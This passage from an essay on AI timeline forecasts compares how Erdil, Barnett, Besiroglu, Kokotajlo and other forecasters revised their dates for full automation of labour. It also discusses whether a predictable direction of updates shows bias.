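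Even the corrected revenue forecast was probably too slow. By the third quarter of 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year. If Erdil meant $100 billion for a single laboratory, neither company had reached that, but both had passed $30 billion.

A reader who later reviewed *AI Timelines* on LessWrong thought that progress had been substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil considered typical, but that Kokotajlo's 2023 forecasts for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

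These errors help explain the move from 40 years to 30, but not the move from 30 to 20, which took only about a month. Erdil's April essay doesn't mention the earlier figure. He may have changed his method more than his opinion, since the podcast figure seems to be a general impression and the essay's is based on revenue and compute.

### Barnett's challenge

Barnett asked Erdil whether he had made any significant update towards longer timelines in the previous three years. If every update had shortened them, Barnett said, the pattern was predictable, and perhaps Erdil should "update all the way" to Barnett's dates, or even Kokotajlo's.

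The challenge depends on the rule of probability that a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next year should therefore be more confident today.

Erdil replied that he hadn't made enough updates to show a bias. He also described an even bigger change from before he knew much about AI, when he might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. Barnett had started from a similar outlook, but with a date in the late 21st century. They agreed that they might have been reacting to the same evidence from different starting points.

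A better defence is that the rule applies only to the average update, so Erdil can expect to move towards shorter timelines in most years without being biased, as long as the rarer moves towards longer ones are larger. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's news will raise his ten-year figure from 30% to 35%. The rule then requires the other 30% of cases to lower it to about 18% on average (0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 18 ≈ 30). His comparison with the dotcom boom implies this pattern, because each year of a boom gives another small reason to think it will continue, and a crash then removes most of those reasons at once.

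Barnett's challenge has become harder to answer since March 2025, though. Erdil's main mistake in 2023 was to expect revenue growth to slow sooner than it did. His 20-year median again depends on a slowdown, but Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. A forecaster whose assumption has failed twice has reason to give it less weight, whichever direction their past updates went.

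A forecaster can also update without changing the date. If the yearly chance is constant, the median stays about 19 years away until the event happens, so the forecast date should move one year later each year. If Erdil still said 2045 in late 2026, he would have shortened his timeline from 20 years to a little over 18.

### What the three have said since

The New York Times interviewed the founders in June 2025, in an article that The Star reprinted as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). According to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a second-hand account of the interview, they believed full automation of labour could take 10 to 30 years. That milestone appears to include physical work, which would make it harder to reach than Erdil's. The range covers all three founders' earlier dates, so it doesn't show that any of them had changed his mind.

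None of the three appears to have published a new dated forecast since then. In their joint essays from October 2025, they are more confident that full automation will happen than they are about when. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argued that someone will "inevitably" build AI agents that fully replace human workers, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that assist people. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. Two weeks later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, again called the automation of all human labour inevitable. They expected wages to collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but most people to become much better off through other income, such as investment returns.

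These essays don't conflict with Erdil's median, because an event can be inevitable and still be 50 years away. But they sound more certain than he did in April, when he told Patel that a 10 to 20% chance of effective global coordination against explosive growth wouldn't be unreasonable.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 15 forecasts, including Erdil's and Besiroglu's, changed between 2023 and April 2026. Most of the forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, though Besiroglu did not. Several moved to later dates during 2025, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. The chart groups forecasts into four dates, so it can't show a change as quick as Erdil's in the spring of 2025. It also uses a looser milestone than his, the automation of "most" purely cognitive labour, and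 its author concedes that this definition fits some of the forecasters' views only loosely.

The chart's author has the same problem as Barnett. He wrote that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, then admitted that he felt he could predict his own.

### Comparison with the research-first forecasters

The AI Futures Project's best-known dates are for its "automated coder" milestone, which covers only programming. The closest match to full automation of remote work is a later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is stricter than Erdil's milestone because most remote jobs don't require a top expert, but looser because it allows a few exceptions.

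In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its August update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. In the 2023 dialogue, he gave four years, or late 2027, for 99% of remote jobs to become automatable. His date for the coder alone is now later than that. He has therefore moved later since 2023, while Erdil has moved earlier, and the 36-year gap between them has probably shrunk by about half.

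Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, made forecasts in August that can be roughly compared with Erdil's. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He also thought the step from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI was quite unlikely to take more than five years once AI also speeds up hardware research. Together, these forecasts suggest at least about a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by January 2035, compared with Erdil's 30% for nearly the same date. Halstead's chance can't be above 80%, because he expects the coder to arrive first.

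Part of that difference comes from the forecasts' assumptions. AI Futures Project now forecasts AI progress assuming that it is as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. Erdil's 30% is not conditional on this. If Halstead thought there was a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2035, a conditional 55% would become about 41%, closing more than half of the gap.

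The group's methods have also moved closer to Erdil's. It now estimates when the automated coder will arrive from revenue, time horizons and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and gets similar dates from all three. But Erdil extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion, whereas the group extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which it assumes is growing five- to sevenfold a year, and stops at the level it would expect when a company has just automated coding.

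Redwood Research published another revision in 2026, in which the forecaster raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The new figure is almost three times the chance Erdil gave to a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress by 2035. But the milestones differ. If experiments need as much compute as Erdil thinks, AI could take over all the research at a laboratory without making that research ten times as fast.
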